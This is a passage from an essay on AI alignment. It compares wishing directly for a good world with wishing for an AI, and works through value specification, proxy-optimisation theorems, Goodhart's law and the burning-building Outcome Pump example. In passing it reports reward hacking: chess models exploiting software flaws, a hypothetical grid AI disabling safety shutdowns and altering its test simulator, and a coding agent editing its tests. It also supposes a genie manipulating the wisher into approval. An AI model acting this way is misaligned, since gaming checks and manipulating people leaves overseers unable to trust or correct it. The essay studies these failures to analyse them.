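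However, a direct wish also imposes one person's will on everyone. For a moment, someone with a powerful genie can interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody else can contest the wording. By Pettit's definition, the wisher dominates all of humanity. So does someone who wishes for an AI, since that person decides that everyone will live with it. Yudkowsky saw that programmers could not escape this problem by leaving decisions to others: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

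A direct wish uses up the wisher's power and can describe a world in which people govern themselves. They might find some features of that world hard to change, but Pettit's definition is about agents, and the wish need not leave any agent who could interfere at will. The AI wish does leave one, unless the AI later gives up its power. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would replace itself or shut down if people would want that on reflection. So Sparrow's argument is mainly a reason not to ask for an AI that stays in charge, and it applies equally to a direct wish for a world with a kindly ruler.

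### Comparing the chances

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the extra steps might matter. Suppose the wisher has a 0.5 chance of getting the specification right, and each later step has a 0.9 chance of going right if all the earlier ones have. For each wish, the table shows the chance after each step that every step so far has gone right.

| Step | Chance it goes right | Direct wish | AI wish |
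|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The genie grants the wish as worded | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The AI's actual goals are the specified ones | 0.9 | not needed | 0.41 |
| The AI and its successors keep those goals | 0.9 | not needed | 0.36 |
| The AI is able to finish the work | 0.9 | not needed | 0.33 |

The direct wish succeeds with probability 0.45 and the AI wish with probability 0.33. The AI wish's three extra steps multiply its chance of success by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. To make up for this, asking for the AI would have to raise the chance of a correct specification from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.69. A wisher who uses the same *U*, or the same pointer to it, in both wishes gets no such increase.

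The table omits domination because domination affects how good a success is, not how likely it is. Suppose a wisher who agrees with Sparrow scores a good world at 100 if people are free, a good world at 80 if the AI remains their master, and every failure at 0. The direct wish then has an expected score of 45 and the AI wish about 26. The AI wish would match the direct wish only if it raised the chance of a right specification to about 0.86.

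This kind of calculation can easily produce a misleadingly low number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. When Trump had passed four stages, this method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets implied 75%. Silver had probably not allowed for how much the earlier successes would reveal about the later stages. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. A determined critic could surely think of ten extra steps for the AI wish, and giving each a probability of 0.9 would cut its estimated chance of success by about two-thirds.

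Carlsmith, whose argument about AI risk multiplies the probabilities of six premises, tried to guard against this by also stating the argument with fewer premises. The wisher can do the same by making a single estimate of how likely the AI is to bring about the good world if the genie makes it exactly as worded. An estimate of 0.9 instead of 0.73 would put the AI wish's chance of success at about 0.41 and the break-even point at about 0.56.

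The table gives the probability that each step goes right if all the earlier ones have, so the product of 0.73 holds even if the steps affect one another. But a wisher may know only that each extra step, taken on its own, goes right 90% of the time. Multiplying those figures gives the right answer only if the three steps are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, if nobody can understand how an AI works, it will be harder to check both its goals and its successors. Suppose that 80% of the AIs the genie might deliver are easy to understand, and that each extra step goes right with a probability of 0.98 for those AIs and 0.58 for the rest. Each step on its own still has a 0.9 chance overall, but the chance that all three go right is now 0.8 × 0.98³ + 0.2 × 0.58³ ≈ 0.79, because the failures are concentrated in the same few AIs. An AI that passes the first step is more likely to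 be an easy one, so its chance of passing the second is about 0.93, and if it does, its chance of passing the third is about 0.95.

| How the extra failures are related | All three steps go right | AI wish succeeds | Specification needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| They are independent | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| They share a cause, as in the example | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
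| They always happen together | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The extra failures could also be correlated with failures in the first two steps. If the AI went wrong only when the specification or the granting had already gone wrong, both wishes would succeed with a probability of 0.45. But if the first two steps have the same chances on both routes, no correlation can raise the AI wish's probability of success above 0.45, because every successful AI wish must also pass those steps.

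Safeguards are less effective when their failures are correlated. Suppose the wisher adds three checks, each of which misses one bad AI in ten. If the checks are independent, a bad AI gets past all three one time in a thousand, but if they always miss the same AIs, it gets past them one time in ten. Rost argues that something like this would happen to political checks on a superintelligent authority. Following an authority's reasoning, holding it to account and contesting its decisions are normally separate protections, but all three depend on people's ability to judge what the authority is doing, so they would weaken together.

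In this example, the specification is the weakest step on both routes, and improving it helps more than improving the genie. A genie that never failed would raise the direct wish's chance of success from 0.45 to only 0.50, while increasing the chance of a correct specification from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise it to 0.63.

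## Specifying the utility function

Both wishes need a description of what is good. If the wisher writes it out, rather than referring to something that determines it, the task is the same for either wish, because the difficulty comes from how many things people care about.

Writers on AI safety call this the complexity of value. Yudkowsky argues that people value many things, and that these do not all reduce to happiness or any other single quantity. A brain is finite, so some finite message would describe every judgement its owner would make, but that message could be very long. In a May 2024 note, he stressed that his point was the length of the message, not whether a very capable AI could learn to predict what people value.

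### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's example, someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building with their aged mother inside, and nobody is close enough to hear a shout. They have an Outcome Pump with a 3D scanner and pattern-matching software. They use a photograph of their mother's head and shoulders to identify her, have the pump extend the match to the rest of her body, and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, an outcome that scores very well because it puts her far from the centre.

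The obvious fix is to forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. With that rule in place, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a longer, contract-style version of the wish. It rules out exploding the building, letting the walls crumble until the building has no boundary, and waiting for a rescue worker to carry out her body after the fire.

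These patches all fail because each one excludes only the outcome the user foresaw. A user who forbids an explosion because it would kill their mother has ruled out one cause of death and left the others possible. Yudkowsky compares the method to programming a computer to add by entering one sum at a time.

A better patch specifies the consequence by asking for her to be outside and alive. Adding "alive" deals with the explosion, the fall and the late recovery at once. But she could be alive with terrible burns. If the wisher adds that she must be unhurt, a giant purple monster could appear and seize her, which would save her but terrify her. If she must also be calm, a wormhole could drop her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. Any of these outcomes is better than her death, so the wording is improving. But each addition is one more thing the wisher values, and the wisher has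 to keep adding until the wording covers everything that could matter to the rescue. Nobody can know in advance what those things are, because they depend on how the genie carries out the wish.

### The immortality wish

The contract-style version parodies a real attempt by the now-defunct Open-Source Wish Project to find precise and safe wording for common wishes such as immortality, wealth, true love and omnipotence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, quotes the latest version of its immortality wish in full.

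The wisher asks to live wherever they choose, in a healthy and apparently normal version of their present body. The body must heal three standard deviations faster than average, given the medicine available. No illness or injury may disable or hurt the wisher for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. They can become younger by saying a set phrase five times, naming an age between 1 and 200, and can die by saying a different phrase five times. "Year" and "day" have the meanings that the international standards body ISO gave them as of 2006.

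This is careful work. In Greek myth, Tithonus received eternal life without eternal youth, and the clause about becoming younger would have saved him. Even so, Yampolskiy calls the wish far from foolproof, and gaps are easy to find:

- The body is to contain the wisher's "current mental state", which could mean a mind that never changes again.
- Fifteen days of agony every year, for ever, would be within the terms.
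- A wisher who asked to be one year old would get a body that could not pronounce the phrase again for some time.
- Nothing in the wish concerns anyone else, so the wisher could end up as the last person alive.

The wording is most exact where the drafters could cite an existing definition, such as the standard for the length of a day. They had no such standard for "healthy", "apparently normal" or "conscious intent", and whether the wish turns out well depends on those words. Yudkowsky's view that the project was futile, except as an illustration of how not to think about genies, seems a little harsh, since writing out the clauses at least shows which words still need to be defined.

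### What a full specification has to settle

A utility function has to settle at least five matters, and the burning building raises all of them.

A utility function first needs a definition of the outcomes it ranks. These have to be whole courses of events, because two futures might both leave the mother safe on the pavement, while in one of them the family dog fetched a fireman and then died under a car. If futures differed in only 30 yes-or-no respects, there would be more than a billion combinations, and each further respect would double the number. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about rules for AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that a foolproof statement of what is unacceptable could require spelling out an exponentially large number of behaviours. Lawmakers face the same problem when companies pay lawyers to find legal ways around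 a tax.

The utility function also needs definitions of the things it refers to. The pump's user identifies their mother with a photograph, but her corpse would match it equally well. Yudkowsky's contract defines her as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half their genes. This excludes adoptive mothers, and if the wisher came from a donated egg, it excludes everyone, because one woman gave birth to them and another shares their genes. "Alive" is equally hard to define. Someone has to decide whether a frozen head is a person, since Yudkowsky asks what to do if a falling beam has crushed everything but the mother's head and a team is waiting outside to freeze it.

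The utility function must also specify how much of one value to give up for another. Most people would accept the dog's death to save their mother's life. Yudkowsky asks whether they would also accept the death of a convicted murderer, or of two, or the loss of every copy and memory of a Bach fugue. He also asks whether their answers would change if their mother had a terminal illness and eighteen months to live.

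The utility function also needs exchange rates for risk. One commenter on the essay imagined a genie choosing between a life of 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and a life of 201 years with a 21% chance. If a painful death is as bad as losing *P* years, the longer life is better when 201 − 0.21*P* is more than 200 − 0.20*P*, or when *P* is below 100. Few people know their own *P*, but the commenter was not worried, because someone who finds a choice this close loses little if the genie gets it wrong. They would mind far more if the genie granted long life by turning them into a fungal colony, and nobody finds that hard to judge. This argument is reassuring about close choices, but not about failures like that of the pump's user, who would have rejected the explosion instantly but used wording that allowed it.

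Finally, whoever writes the function has to decide whose values count. The mother may not want a fireman to risk his life for her, and the fireman has a view too. A wish about the whole world affects billions of people, who disagree about what is fair or even what is truthful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that even a single person rarely has a consistent utility function. Experiments have repeatedly found people violating the basic rules of consistent choice. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can represent their preferences, so the writer has to overrule at least one of those preferences.

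### What happens to a value left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a specification with something left out can be much worse than merely incomplete.

The model represents the world as a set of attributes, which are amounts of the things a person cares about. The person's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot receives a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for *U* that includes only some of the attributes. The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes. The robot then changes the world to maximize the proxy.

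The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's utility function will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it to get more of an attribute that the function includes.

That might be harmless, so the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Take any level of utility, however low. Optimising any such incomplete proxy will eventually bring *U* down to that level or below it if two things hold:

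1. For every level *u*, the possible worlds with *U* of at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*.
2. The minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while *U* kept returning to a tolerable level.

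A small case shows the theorem at work. Suppose a world has 12 units of resources to divide between health (*a*), learning (*b*) and friendship (*c*), and

*U* = ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 12.

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, and makes it terrible to have almost none of something. The best division is 4 units each, which gives *U* = 3 ln 4 ≈ 4.16. Suppose the wisher forgets friendship and asks for the highest possible ln *a* + ln *b*. The table shows how the world changes as resources move out of friendship.

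| Health | Learning | Friendship | Proxy | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

Until friendship falls to 4, everything that raises the proxy also raises *U*. After that, further increases in the proxy lower *U*. The last step shown adds about 0.015 to the proxy and subtracts 2.29 from *U*. As friendship approaches zero, the proxy levels off just below 3.6, while *U* falls without limit.

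Both conditions matter. If *U* were *a* + *b* + *c*, the first condition would fail. A unit of health would always make up for a lost unit of friendship, so forgetting friendship would leave *U* at 12. If *U* keeps its logarithms but friendship cannot fall below 3, the second condition fails. The robot then stops at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, where *U* is about 4.11, very close to the best possible. So the theorem applies only to omissions of things that people cannot do without and that a genie can take away almost completely.

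Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. They leave well-being out of the proxy because it is extremely hard to measure, while revenue is easy. In the simulation, optimizing a proxy made of any two of these attributes improved things at first but eventually made them worse than at the start.

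### The proven remedies

The same paper describes several ways to avoid this result, most of which require the further assumption that tastes and limits are smooth and show diminishing returns.

One option is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the small case, this would keep friendship at 8. The world would never get worse, but its utility would stay at 3.47 because health and learning already share the other 4 units equally.

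Another option is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case a robot may give up an enormous amount of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. But suppose the robot is efficient, so that whatever it takes from unmentioned attributes goes into the mentioned ones. The person can then name the attributes that matter most at the moment, relative to the resources needed to improve them, and let the robot improve those for a short time before choosing again. In the table, the person would start at the first row, ask for health and learning until the third row, and then stop.

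Combining the two remedies leads to the best world. At each step, the person names only the most and least urgent attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Starting from 2, 2 and 8, an exchange between health and friendship gives 5, 2 and 5, and then one between health and learning gives 3.5, 3.5 and 5. *U* rises from 3.47 to 3.91 and then 4.11, and further exchanges bring it arbitrarily close to 4.16.

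These remedies are less useful to someone with one wish. Replacing the proxy takes a second instruction, which the wisher lacks unless the first wish provides for it. Holding everything else fixed takes only one instruction, but the genie has to know what "everything else" includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list is long and nobody knows what is on it. Holding everything else fixed is also a poor fit for a wish for a much better world, which would differ from this one in many ways that the wisher never mentioned.

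### Naming everything and still getting it wrong

A wisher might leave nothing out and still get the trade-offs wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute a person cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. A world is efficient if people can't have more of one attribute without less of another. If the possible worlds are bounded, then for every efficient world, some such proxy ranks it highest, even the one people like least. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but it could still spend the whole budget on the cheapest ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible.

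How much this matters depends on how wrong the rates are. If the wisher in the small case remembers friendship but gives it half its proper weight, the genie divides the resources into 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4, and *U* is 4.01, which is not disastrous. With a hundredth of its proper weight, friendship gets about 0.06 units and *U* drops to 0.76. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad proxies exist. How likely they are depends on how people or training processes come up with proxies, and the authors expect most natural ones would do well if they had to resemble people's values closely.

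Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to measure how much a safe objective has to contain. They consider objectives that score outcomes only, and an agent capable enough to find the best plan under whatever objective it has. Their result is roughly

bits needed ≥ *D* ÷ *p*

Here *D* grows with the gap between an acceptable result and what the agent would produce if it maximised an arbitrary objective, and *p* is the best chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The formula divides by *p* because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If a given outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the designer needs about a million acceptable outcomes. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, an acceptable result is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would yield 0.01.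 Then *D* is about 2.3 bits and, with the same *p*, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

That is within Yudkowsky's range of a hundred to a billion bits, but it depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are more regular than this. Anyone who knows that the mother's death in a fall would be bad can work out that her death in an explosion would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues also consider the case where similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement could stay just as large. But they still assume that the value of one group of outcomes reveals nothing about the value of another, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. A real wisher could therefore need far fewer bits.

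### How hard the genie pushes

In the table for the small case, the flawed proxy helped the wisher up to a point, but did harm once the genie favoured high scores too strongly.

Cross and colleagues describe an example with two trains and two switches. People rate the four results at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy agrees about the first three but gives the crash a score of 1. One of the optimisers they describe makes the chance of each result proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by *e* to the power of *k* times its score, where *k* is the strength of the optimisation. This is the Outcome Pump's rule, with a chance of escaping a reset that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose a crash ordinarily has a probability of 1% and each of the other results 33%.

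| Strength *k* | Chance of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | under 0.01 |

Optimising gently is better than not optimising, even when the score rates a train crash as the best possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, whatever the limit on how much information about people's values an objective can contain, some objective within that limit is better than none if the agent's capability is low enough.

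This is one side of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large errors are. Suppose a wording's scores are off by less than a point out of 100 for most worlds, but 1,000 points too high for one world in ten million. A genie that considers a hundred worlds will almost certainly not encounter such an error. One that considers a billion will encounter about a hundred of these overrated worlds and rate one of them highest.

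The wisher would like to stop at the *k* = 5 row. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find that row in advance, because it depends on the gap between the specification and the true goal, and anyone who could write down that gap could write down the goal. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, for example by stopping training early and leaving a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect small ambiguities in an AI's instructions to matter more as the AI gets better at planning. In a milder case that has already occurred, researchers told AI models to win against a chess program, and some models that judged it too strong to beat fairly exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

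Part of Maier and colleagues' argument applies only to the AI wish. Training with limited data and computing power never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, so the AI would learn even a perfect *U* with errors. The rest applies to both wishes, especially the direct wish, because a genie that can remake the world at once may optimize harder than any AI.

### Whether constraints are enough

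In arguments about wishes, someone often proposes a goal, a critic finds a disastrous way to meet it, the first person adds a constraint, and the critic finds another way. After a few rounds, everyone agrees that it is hopeless. The essay mentioned earlier, which proposed penalising an AI for seizing control, argues that this conclusion tacitly assumes the chance of disaster stays high no matter how many constraints people add. The chance might instead fall from 99% with the first wording to 90% with the second and 80% with the third. Adding constraints would then be more like debugging a program. If each one removed a tenth of the remaining risk, 44 of them would bring it from 99% to below 1%.

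The essay proposes simple constraints, each of which excludes plans that the others might allow. Its example request is for at most a million paperclips, made within a year for under $10,000, without directly or indirectly causing any human death. An AI that planned to hide for decades while it gained strength would miss the deadline. One that released a self-copying machine before the deadline would sooner or later cause a death. The ban on causing deaths would also make conquering the world far harder, since the AI would have to avoid even one fatal accident.

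Someone commenting on the burning building took a similar view. They hoped they would use the pump if they had no other way to get their mother out, because removing even some of the bad outcomes might be an improvement. The pump's rule supports this, provided that they do not ask for distance from the building. Suppose that, without the pump, the mother has a 10% chance of getting out alive within ten minutes and a 5% chance of leaving the building dead, and otherwise does not get out in time. Asking for her to be outside within ten minutes rules out the last group of outcomes. This raises her chance of getting out alive from 10% to 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%, although the wish still allows her to leave the building dead.

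Another commenter feared that a military plane might crash nearby and set off a nuclear weapon. Someone replied that such events are extremely rare among those that would fulfil the request. This is correct if the user asks for her to be outside, because the pump then doesn't change the relative odds of the successful futures. It doesn't hold if the user asks for her to be as far away as possible, because the pump would then give extra weight to a nuclear explosion that throws her farther.

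Each constraint excludes some bad worlds, but how much this reduces the risk depends on the genie. With a likeliest-world genie, the risk falls according to how probable the excluded worlds were, much as the essay predicts. With a highest-scoring genie, closing 99 loopholes out of 100 may achieve nothing if the last one scores best. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but doubt that anyone could list all such failures in advance. They imagine an AI that maintains a power grid's software and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It relaxes the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

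A constraint can be useful without being exact. In the small case, suppose a wisher forgot friendship in the main request but added that it must not fall below 1. Instead of a catastrophe, they would end up with *U* at 3.41, only slightly worse than the 3.47 they started with. But the wisher has to know that friendship needs a floor. If the world contained a fourth value that they had never thought of, the genie would drain that one instead.

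Bengio and colleagues also think a complete guarantee is unattainable and people will have to accept a lower standard. They compare this standard to the one in aviation, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can work to that target because they have records of many flights, but a person with one wish has no such records.

A constraint against killing anyone is also harder to satisfy when the wish is larger. A factory can make a million paperclips without killing anyone, but hardly any plan to improve the whole world could avoid causing a death, since building enough hospitals would probably cause at least one fatal accident. The wisher would have to say how many deaths to allow, whose, and for what benefit, which brings back the exchange rates that the constraint was supposed to avoid.

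The case for constraints is therefore strongest for modest requests that ordinary means can satisfy, and for genies or AIs that take the easiest route. The theorems about proxies are most relevant to open-ended requests, which ask for as much as possible of something, when the genie is powerful enough to sacrifice everything else for it. A wish for the best possible world is open-ended. The wisher could ask for something more modest, for example that nobody die of malaria after the next twenty years. A likeliest-world genie would probably grant this through vaccines and mosquito control, but a highest-scoring genie would have no reason to prefer that to a world without people.

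## Pointing at the wisher's judgement instead of writing it out

People can tell a good rescue from a bad one when they see it, even if they could never write down everything they value. Anyone would reject a rescue that used a gas explosion, though hardly anyone would think to forbid it in advance. *Indirect specification* relies on this ability by pointing the genie to something such as the wisher's considered judgement, instead of giving it a written utility function.

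A genie can consult the wisher's judgement in two ways. It can wait for the wisher's real verdict, which requires only a button for the wisher to press, but the wisher is then part of the world that the genie is rearranging. It can instead predict the verdict, which leaves the wisher alone but requires a way to predict a human mind. Whether an indirect wish needs anything like an AI depends largely on whether the button is enough.

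### "Do what I should wish for"

Yudkowsky uses an example to explain the gap between what a person asks for and what they want. One of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, roughly what he would choose if he knew better, is for box B. Yudkowsky advises that anyone who finds a genie in a bottle should probably lock the bottle away unless the genie pays attention to volition.

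"I wish for you to do what I should wish for" points at the wisher's judgement instead of writing it out. But as Yudkowsky's essay on wishes points out, the genie would interpret the wish using its own "should function", the procedure by which it already decides what ought to happen. A safe genie therefore doesn't need the wish, and any other genie would get "should" wrong too. The Outcome Pump has no such procedure, so it could do nothing with the sentence. The wish works only on a genie that could already do the AI's job, so it gives nobody a reason to ask for an AI.

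A commenter on the essay tried a version that refers to the wisher instead: "I wish for you to interpret my wishes how I interpret them." Others objected that a person often has a dozen conflicting impulses, and which of them wins may depend on sleep or lunch. The person's answers may also change with the order of the questions or with what they have been studying. Large parts of the interpretation do not exist until somebody asks. To fill them in, the genie would need a model of the wisher that gives the right answers even to questions the wisher has never considered, which one critic described as wanting the genie "to do all the work of being you".

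Some of this instability is harmless, because the answers that change with the wisher's mood are often choices between nearly equal options. It matters more if the genie can choose when to ask for approval. Suppose the wisher would approve of a mediocre world on one day in twenty. A genie that picks the day can get approval every time. If the wish instead fixes ten days in advance and requires approval on all of them, the mediocre world passes about once in ten trillion tries, provided that the wisher's moods on those days are independent. A world that the wisher would approve of on 99 days out of 100 still passes with a probability of 0.90. Requiring repeated approval therefore protects against moods while rejecting few good worlds, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that the wisher makes every day.

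### A genie with the wisher's standards

Asking for a genie that shares all of the wisher's judgement criteria has the flaw described earlier: the genie can change the criteria, or kill the wisher, leaving none to share. The change need not look like an attack. One commenter on the essay joked that formalising human morality is easy: you choose a formal system close enough to present morality for people to learn, eliminate all human culture, raise new people in the system, and start again whenever their values drift. The people end up matching the system perfectly because they have been changed to fit it.

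The wisher can prevent this by adding a date. If the wish refers to "my standards as they were when I began to speak", the genie gains nothing by changing the wisher afterwards. But the person who held those standards a moment ago is no longer available for questions, which rules out the button and means the genie has to predict the answers.

Specifying a date also preserves the wisher's errors. Another commenter feared that present human morality might be inconsistent or miss undiscovered aspects of reality. Formalising it for an AI could then be like formalising Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the sun going round the earth. Someone else agreed and said this was the reason for coherent extrapolated volition, which uses the standards people would have if they knew more and thought more.

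This wish is for a new genie that acts on the wisher's standards, so it is an AI wish. The direct version is a wish for the world that would rank highest by those standards, and adding a date works equally well.

### Waiting for the wisher to be satisfied

The Outcome Pump's Emergency Regret Button was no use to the wisher killed by the falling beam. A commenter on the essay proposed instead a pump whose only setting was to reset time unless a satisfied user entered a lengthy password. The commenter called this cheating by using "yourself as the genie".

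The reversal matters because a dead user can't press a regret button. Suppose that out of every 1,000 futures in which the mother leaves the building, 600 go well, 300 leave the wisher alive and horrified, and 100 kill the wisher first. A perfect regret button removes the 300, but the wisher is dead in one in seven of the remaining futures. A password that only a satisfied wisher enters leaves just the 600. The password has to be long, because random key presses will match a given four-digit code about once in 10,000 tries, but a given twelve-digit code only once in a trillion.

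The password also replaces the photograph, the scanner and the distance from the building's centre. Nobody has to define "mother" or "alive", because the wisher looks at what has happened and decides. This requires a keypad but no AI, so it is the best example of an indirect wish that a mindless device can grant.

But the pump detects only the password, and a person can enter it for other reasons. The commenter who suggested the password admitted that the wisher's brain might spontaneously rewire itself to hate the mother, though this seemed far less likely than a proper rescue. Someone else imagined an opponent of Outcome Pumps forcing the wisher to enter it at gunpoint. In another proposal, a future version of the wisher, identified by DNA and an unbroken bodily history, would have a year to write "ABRACADABRA" and a sum of money showing how much the outcome was worth. The reply was "Genie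 takes over your body." Similarly, the coding agent in *AIs as Modern Genies* edits the tests it is supposed to pass.

The natural fix is to forbid coercion. One commenter on the essay suggested that a genie able to foresee the results of its actions could choose any path that ends with the wisher saying, without coercion, "thanks genie, great job". Someone replied that defining "coercion" would be an exhausting project of its own. Telling the genie not to manipulate the wisher's brain except through the senses would be a big first step, but it would still let the genie make a powerful argument that the wisher doesn't really want their mother to live.

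One participant doubted that an argument could go against someone's inclinations and still persuade them more than its truth deserved. An argument that persuaded by giving good reasons would be welcome, even if its conclusion looked bad at first. The reply was that it is safer to assume that irresistible bad arguments exist, because being wrong about this could destroy the world. The Outcome Pump doesn't need an irresistible argument. It keeps any future in which the wisher comes to accept the outcome, including one in which a kind neighbour explains that the mother was old and ill and that her death was a mercy. Ordinary consolation like this is much more common than a rewired brain, and no sensible definition of coercion would cover it.

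A wisher may also be satisfied only because they don't know all the consequences. In another commenter's example, a dam bursts just upriver, and the flood puts out the fire and carries the mother to safety, then wipes out a town ten miles downstream. The wisher could enter the password before hearing about the town. Waiting longer would help, but a wish about the whole world has consequences that take decades to appear, and the wisher will learn of most of them only through other people.

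### Ten sixes

Freak outcomes such as a rewired brain become a danger when genuine success is very improbable. One commenter on the essay proposed adding a random source to the keypad as a failsafe. In a simple version, the machine also presses the "satisfied" button if a die rolls *N* sixes in a row. This gives the pump a harmless way to meet its condition, and that is usually what will happen if everything else is less likely.

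The probability of ten sixes is (1/6)¹⁰, or about 1.65 in 100 million. Suppose the chance of a rewired brain is 1 in a trillion. The table shows what the wisher gets for three chances of an honest rescue. All the probabilities except the one for the die are invented, and the figures ignore breakdowns.

| Ordinary chance of a rescue | No die: rescue | No die: rewired brain | With die: rescue | With die: ten sixes | With die: rewired brain |
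|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 thousand | over 99.99% | 1 in 100 million | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99% | 1% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% | 0.006% |

In the first row, the rescue is about 6,000 times as likely as ten sixes, so the die hardly matters. In the second row, ten sixes come up about 99.4% of the time while the building burns. The die is most useful in the third row, because the wisher almost certainly gets nothing when they would otherwise almost certainly have ended up with a rewired brain.

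The die does not change how likely a rescue is relative to a rewired brain, which in the second row is 100 to 1 with or without it. Adding the die there gives up nearly all the rescues to avoid a 1% chance of the rewired brain. If getting nothing counts as zero, this is worthwhile only if the rewired brain is more than 100 times as bad as the rescue is good.

The wisher also needs a rough idea of the probabilities to choose *N*. Five sixes in a row have a probability of 1 in 7,776, so the pump would produce them more than half the time even when the alternative is the 1-in-10,000 rescue. Sixteen have a probability of about 1 in 2.8 trillion, so they are less likely than the rewired brain and give little protection from it. A pump that breaks down once in a million runs already has a cruder failsafe of this kind, and would break down about 60 times as often as it rolled ten sixes.

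The die guards only against outcomes less likely than its own roll, and many terrible outcomes are more likely than that. If the gunman has a probability of 1 in a million and the rescue 1 in 10 billion, the wisher will enter the password at gunpoint about 98% of the time. The same problem arises with the consoling neighbour and the flooded town. The die also works only with a genie that favours likely worlds. A genie that picks the highest-scoring world, and gives every press of the button the same score, has no reason to choose the die.

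A commenter recalled science fiction about a chemical that worked similarly, which another identified as the thiotimoline of Isaac Asimov's stories. In the first commenter's account, the chemical had to get wet. Someone satisfied with events could pour water on it. There was some risk that a hurricane would form and soak it instead, but this was usually small because pouring water is easy and hurricanes are rare. The chemical did real damage only if someone locked it in a very strong safe, because water could then reach it only by violent means. A password has the same drawback if it is so hard to enter that even a satisfied wisher will probably fail, because strange futures then gain an advantage.

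These calculations also assume that "ordinary probability" means roughly what it does in everyday life. In a later exchange under the essay, one reader argued that only very improbable wishes are unsafe, because people get out of burning buildings alive far more often than explosions throw them out. Others replied that the pump's results depend on what physics allows from the moment someone switches it on, not on how often such things usually happen. Five minutes of physics may leave very little to chance, so the least improbable change that meets the pump's condition might be a fault in its sensors, or a small disturbance in a fireman's brain that makes him set out earlier. Nobody settled the question, but if the replies are right, the keypad's wiring may be the weakest part of the arrangement, and the designer should use a random source whose odds are known at that scale. A tumbling die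 may not qualify.

Someone who wishes for the whole world to go well is probably asking for something less likely than rolling ten sixes. For them, the die would usually turn a disaster into a wasted wish, which is a benefit, but it would also waste most of the wishes that would have succeeded.

### Hearing the plan first

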